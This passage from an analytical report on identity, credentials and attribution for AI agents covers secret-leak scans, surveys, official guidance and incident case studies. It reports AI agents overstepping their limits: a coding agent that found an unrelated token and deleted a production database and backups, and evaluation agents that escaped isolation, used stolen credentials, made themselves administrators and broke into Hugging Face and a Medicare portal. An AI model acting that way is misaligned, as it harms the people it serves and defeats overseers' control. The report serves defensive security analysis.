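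A smaller project suggests that ignored warnings are a large part of the problem. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian traced leaked private keys to website certificates and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, but fewer than 10% responded. GitGuardian then contacted the certificate authorities, which can revoke a certificate without waiting for its owner, and they revoked all the certificates. A firm might therefore do better to let an administrator revoke leaked keys than to rely on each employee to do it.

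#### Copies on one machine

The malware Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages and collected secrets from every developer machine that installed one. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and caches.

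On Ana's laptop, the code agent could get the mail agent's key without access to the mail agent's settings file if the key is also in a cache the code agent can read. Deleting the key from one file would leave about seven copies.

All the machines had installed an infected package, so they weren't a random sample, and 59% were servers that build software automatically. The report's text gives the share of machines holding more than ten secrets as about 30%, but the company's website gives 44%, which matches the counts in the website's chart.

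#### Inside companies

Public code probably understates the problem. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Data from customers of its governance product come closer to measuring sharing than the public scans do. Of the rule violations the product flagged, 60.4% were secrets overdue for replacement and 15.6% were duplicated secrets, which the company associates with people copying a credential into new programs and projects. These are percentages of violations, not of all secrets.

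### What people report in surveys

Finding out how a firm hands out its keys takes a survey, because a scan can't show it. Several of the surveys on agents and credentials cover respondents' worries instead.

Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025) surveyed more than 5,700 people. It found that 50.8% of developers were concerned about agents making unauthorised or excessive API calls, and about 46% about AI systems sharing or leaking API credentials. The second figure measures concern, so it doesn't show how many developers had seen a leak or let agents share keys. A developer who gives every agent its own key may well worry more about leaks than one who has never thought about them. Postman, which makes software for designing and testing APIs, has a commercial interest in the subject because it also sells a product for managing and controlling agents.

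Okta, which sells identity software, reported in *Businesses at Work 2026* (2026) that 99% of respondents called identity and access management important to adopting AI successfully, and 52% called it very important. Few people would probably call it unimportant, so the 52% is more informative, because it means that nearly half chose a weaker answer. Okta's *Survey* of business software buyers found that agents with too much access were their second-highest security concern. Okta used this finding to urge software makers to adopt a protocol that it supports.

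The Nexus Guard's post *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials* reports results from a 2026 survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners, which it attributes to AGAT Software. In the survey, 45.6% of technical teams relied on shared API keys for authentication between agents, and 21.9% treated agents as independent entities with their own identity and access.

The post's title presents the first figure as a percentage of agents, but the survey counted teams. Suppose one team has 50 agents that share one key, and nine other teams each have one agent with its own key. Then 10% of the teams use shared keys, but 85% of the agents do. The actual percentage of agents using shared keys could be higher or lower than 45.6%, depending on how many agents each team runs.

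The question is also about agents authenticating to one another. A team could use a shared key between its agents and still give each of them a separate credential for the customer-records service, or do the reverse. The figures come second-hand from a blog post, so they are weaker evidence than the two scans, whose counting methods are documented.

### What official guidance recommends

Official advice comes from experts who see many systems, but it is mostly based on their judgement rather than on measurements.

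#### The six security agencies

The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tells developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal", with its own keys or certificates. It warns that attackers can steal credentials that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected, and recommends credentials that expire when the job is done.

The agencies also want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. The example firm's registry would have 13 entries. The comparison would reveal an agent that Ben had started and forgotten about, and during an incident the firm could look up which key to revoke.

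Even with thirteen identities, any of four users could be behind an action by the support agent. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring a recorded chain of grants and an expiry time whenever an agent delegates authority. It doesn't prescribe a token format, so the firm would still have to choose one that names both the user and the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. It also recommends mutual TLS for calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", but this overstates what mutual TLS does, because it leaves no signed record of each request. Elsewhere the guidance calls for signed commands, which could provide such a record.

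Like cached token checks, permission decisions can become outdated. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old decisions to reach account functions that should require a new check every time. The agencies therefore recommend checking identity and authorisation on each request, though they don't discuss the added delay or what should happen if the checking service fails.

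Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. That probably rules out a support agent that can delete customer records, however good its credentials are.

#### NIST's project

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, is mostly a list of questions, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. The paper also proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products.

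The first phase would cover agents that a company runs for itself, but not agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources. Outside agents are the harder part of the problem for an online service with thousands of customers, because the service can't inspect those customers' registries or laptops.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November. The later NIST blog post, which draws on those responses, criticises sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on people to approve actions. It recommends that companies give agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, and names OAuth and SPIFFE as suitable starting points.

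NIST is less confident about consumers' agents. If someone gives an agent the password to a shopping account, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the person. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents credentials bound to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows what exists so far. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

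| Output | Status |
|---|---|
| Concept paper | Published in February 2026 |
| Summary of comments | Released on an online resource hub |
| Blog post on weak identity practices | Published |
| Blog post on principles for agent identity | Planned |
| Project description | Still to come |
| Demonstration with commercial products | Planned |
| Practice guide based on the demonstration | Planned |

Firms can read NIST's view of what to avoid, but they can't yet copy a working example from its laboratory. The working example may be the most valuable part, because it could show whether products from different companies keep both the user's and the agent's names through to the final log.

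#### How much the experts agree

The two bodies agree that agents need separate identities and short-lived credentials. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST consultation, in which Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others similarly asked for unique, verifiable credentials and revocation at machine speed. It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

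Many of these companies would profit if firms took the advice. SpruceID, for instance, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds digital identity infrastructure. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and government agencies with nothing to sell also give it. But NIST drew its post partly from such comments, so the post and the comments aren't fully independent evidence.

Agencies disagree more about human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve actions where a mistake would be serious, while NIST warns that people who see too many requests stop reading them. A firm can follow both by asking for approval rarely, perhaps when the support agent deletes a record but not when it looks one up.

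Some experts also doubt that current standards are enough to build on. Hushmesh, another company working on identity, argues in a comment on the NIST post that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the infrastructure, operators and key management behind it, and that existing protocols don't cover these.

### How often attribution fails

None of these sources measures how often a firm tries to identify an agent and its user and can't.

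The 53% of servers with static credentials and the 45.6% of teams with shared keys can't be multiplied to estimate how often attribution fails, because the first figure counts public software projects and the second counts teams. A static or shared key also doesn't always make attribution fail.

The count of OAuth servers could mislead in the other direction, by making attribution look better than it is. Astrix's 8.5% includes any server that uses OAuth, even if the service it connects to logs only Ana's name and not the agent's. Replacing every static key with an OAuth token would greatly change the scan results but might not improve that log.

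A firm could use its own logs to estimate how often attribution fails, without a controlled experiment. An investigator would try to name the agent and user behind each of 200 randomly chosen entries that programs created, and someone else would check the answers against the harnesses' records. The firm should count wrong names separately from entries the investigator couldn't resolve, because a wrong name may lead it to revoke the wrong agent's access or blame the wrong employee.

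## What incidents and disputes show

Published incidents can't show how often attribution fails either. A deleted database is likely to be reported, but a firm that quickly revokes one agent's key has little reason to write about it. Nobody counts the requests that firms attribute correctly. But a detailed account of one failure can show which step went wrong and whether a separate identity for the agent would have changed the outcome.

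### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, runs AI chatbots on company websites. Customers connect it to other services, including Google Workspace and Salesforce, which stores customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

In August 2025, thieves used those tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that the thieves had both access and refresh tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Google found that the thefts began by 8 August, continued until at least 18 August, and didn't involve any vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, which received valid tokens and answered the requests.

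McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, says Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. If the intruders took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Short-lived access tokens don't help much against a thief who also has the refresh token.

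Salesforce's log would normally attribute the thieves' queries to Drift, because they used a token issued to Drift. To distinguish them from Drift's own queries, an investigator would need other details, such as network addresses or unusually large exports. The thieves deleted their query jobs to hide what they had done, but TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a repost of Google's advisory, notes that the logs survived, so investigators could still look for the queries. Google's name for the thieves, UNC6395, is only a tracking label for an unidentified group.

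On 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Salesloft didn't mention in the alert that the tokens had been stolen, and Google issued a public warning six days later. In *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace. It also reports that Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

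Customers whose data nobody had touched therefore lost the connection too. Their employees could presumably keep using Salesforce, because the revoked tokens belonged to Drift. Revoking them was more selective than revoking a shared API key. But the alert came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so faster revocation wouldn't have helped much unless someone had noticed the theft sooner.

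Revoking Drift's tokens also left other credentials working. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), those records included support cases, where customers may well paste a key when asking for help. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) adds that the thieves went after tokens for Drift's other connections, and that Google advised customers to treat all of these tokens as compromised.

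Drift already had its own identity at Salesforce, and the thieves took it over. Tokens tied to a private key would have been harder to reuse, unless the thieves had also taken the key. The theft is strong evidence that replacing static keys with bearer tokens isn't enough, particularly when one supplier holds tokens for hundreds of customers.

### One key per agent at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that each agent gets its own API key for posting when it registers. Early in 2026, researchers at Wiz found another key, for the site's database, in code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Anyone could use that key to read and change the whole database.

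Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database* reports that the database contained 1.5 million agent tokens, and that anyone with a token could impersonate its agent. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included OpenAI API keys in plain text. Moltbook couldn't revoke those keys because they belonged to accounts at OpenAI.

Moltbook's records linked agents to people. Okta describes a table of owners with the email addresses they registered with. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. That average may not reflect a typical owner, since Moltbook did not limit registrations and one person with a short script could have created millions of agents.

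These records could not distinguish agents from people, though. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that Moltbook had no way to verify whether an "agent" was AI or "just a human with a script". An owner could publish a post under an agent's name by sending an ordinary web request. Once the database was open, the same post could have come from a stranger with a copied token, or from someone who had edited the database directly without needing a token.

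CPO Magazine reports that Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, although Neowin reports that Wiz could still change posts after an initial fix. Closing the database doesn't disable tokens that people have already copied. If Moltbook couldn't tell which tokens those were, it would have to replace all 1.5 million, even though separate keys for each agent would normally let it revoke them selectively.

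Storing only hashes of the tokens would have stopped someone who could read the database from using the tokens to post. But someone who could also write to the database could have changed posts, or replaced an agent's hash with the hash of a token they had made up.

Giving each agent a separate identity would not by itself have changed the outcome, because every agent already had one. Attestation could make the credentials harder to copy and show which program sent a post. It wouldn't prove that an AI wrote the post, because an owner can write a program that publishes whatever they type.

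### A coding agent with too much access at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies and keeps its data with the hosting company Railway. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

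According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an AI agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched the code and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. One API call deleted both the volume, which held PocketOS's live database, and the backups stored with it.

Most of the story comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent "confessed in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. A model's explanation of why it did something may be wrong. The harness's record of tool calls would be better evidence of what the agent did, though it might not explain why.

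There is better evidence for the deletion itself. Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and that its customers lost reservations and sign-ups until Railway restored the data from off-site backups. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* says Railway has since patched its API to prevent similar incidents.

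Crane could identify the agent because it was working for his company and had left a conversation he could read, but Railway had only a valid token to identify it by.

Revocation couldn't have prevented the damage. Even if Railway had checked the token's status on every call, the token would have passed, because nobody had yet decided to revoke it. Revoking it afterwards would also stop whatever program the token was originally for.

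A separate identity for the agent wouldn't have helped either, as long as the agent could read and use a more powerful token. PocketOS needed to keep that token out of the agent's reach or limit what the token could do. The Verge reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, Railway could have refused to delete the live data, even without knowing that the sender was an agent.

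### A shopping agent in a customer's session

PocketOS didn't mean to give its agent that access. Amazon objects to a shopping assistant acting in customers' Amazon accounts even though the customers who use it want it to. The assistant is part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity.

*9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes an appeal court's description of how Perplexity's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Its requests to Amazon therefore appear to come from the customer's browser and use the customer's logged-in session. This is impersonation in the technical sense, even though the customer has asked for it.

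Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (the label software uses to describe itself) that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also complained about having to filter out AI-generated ad views before charging advertisers. So Amazon has a reason to distinguish agents from people even when the customer wanted the purchase.

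Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its claims rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when its assistant, Comet, was shopping for someone (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity from using Comet to shop on Amazon. The appeal court paused that order about a week later (Weld, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*, 2026).

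On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeal court vacated the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the court the first federal appeal court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win, because it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They sent the case back to the district court. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the ruling covers only the facts then before the court and doesn't set broader legal principles for AI agents.

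The court was deciding who "accesses" a computer under those laws, not which program sent a request. Amazon might still want a log that names both the customer and the assistant, whoever is legally responsible. Vacating the order against Perplexity also doesn't require Amazon to let the assistant in.

The court order was meant to revoke one agent's access for every customer while letting the customers keep their own. It came about four months after Amazon sued and was paused about a week later. Amazon could end a customer's session much faster, but that would also log the customer out, and the assistant could return as soon as the customer logged back in.

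A separate agent identity could have changed this case more than any of the others. With a delegation token, Amazon could have logged both the customer and the assistant, and blocked the assistant without affecting customers. Customers could also have revoked the assistant's access without changing their passwords. But Perplexity would have had to cooperate, and developers have little reason to give their agents a reliable identity when a service intends to use it to block them.

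### Four days to connect two investigations

In two 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Neither delay is by itself evidence about static keys or VPNs. Exposed user tokens and stolen VPN credentials played a part in the first intrusion, but OpenAI also took days to recognise what its agents had done. The second intrusion didn't require an account or password.

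The first began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident says agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They found publicly exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They used these credentials and several software flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

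Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to MyJoyOnline, the company could already say that the intruder had used autonomous AI, but not whose AI it was. The credentials would have led back to the users who had exposed them or to Hugging Face's own systems, not to OpenAI.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. It had also found an OpenAI host name and the same outside storage account in its investigation.

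Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI linked the two investigations because the same credentials appeared in both. It made the connection four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the break-in began.

#### A shared credential inside OpenAI

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Sharing a credential normally makes it hard to tell which workload did what. Yet when a tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, responders traced it to the right evaluation. Attribution worked in this case, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary.

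On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. It took that copy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over two days, removed the shared credential from new workloads. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within days agents had reached the internet through a different flaw, which revoking their credentials hadn't fixed.

Later, agents running on another model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity. They used it to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Revoking old tokens can't stop someone who can sign new ones, so OpenAI also had to replace the signing key.

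On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began disabling the evaluation everywhere. At first, it also blocked outbound network access for every workload in that research environment, including other researchers' work.

Giving each workload its own identity could have helped OpenAI find the responsible agents and revoke their access individually, but it wouldn't have stopped agents that could make themselves administrators. It also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much, because the agents there were using other people's credentials and didn't need their own.

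### Three months to report the Medicare intrusion

The second intrusion happened before the attack on Hugging Face but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that, at that stage, nobody was believed to have accessed personal information.

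Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in parliament. The last column shows the number of days since the previous event.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 29 |
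| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 4 |

OpenAI identified its own agent by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the company started this review partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, the Medicare intrusion might have gone unnoticed for longer.

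OpenAI told the agency by email that the agent had got the server to carry out instructions without a private account or password. A log of the portal's traffic might have recorded when the requests arrived and from what address, but there was no account name to look up. There was also no credential to revoke, so Services Australia had to repair the portal.

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Other parts of the government, including the Prime Minister's office, didn't hear about the incident until nine days later.

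A separate identity for the agent probably wouldn't have changed much, because the portal didn't require users to identify themselves. If the agent had labelled its requests as coming from OpenAI, Services Australia would have known whom to contact, but only if it had noticed the requests.

Better monitoring seems to have made more difference. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in parliamentary testimony that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account of one case, but it suggests that a developer can find out what its agents are doing in much less than 54 days.

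Australia's government ordered a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but didn't release the findings. One recommendation is to consider requiring developers to report AI safety incidents within a set time. Such a rule could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email, but would have done less to shorten the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the intrusion.
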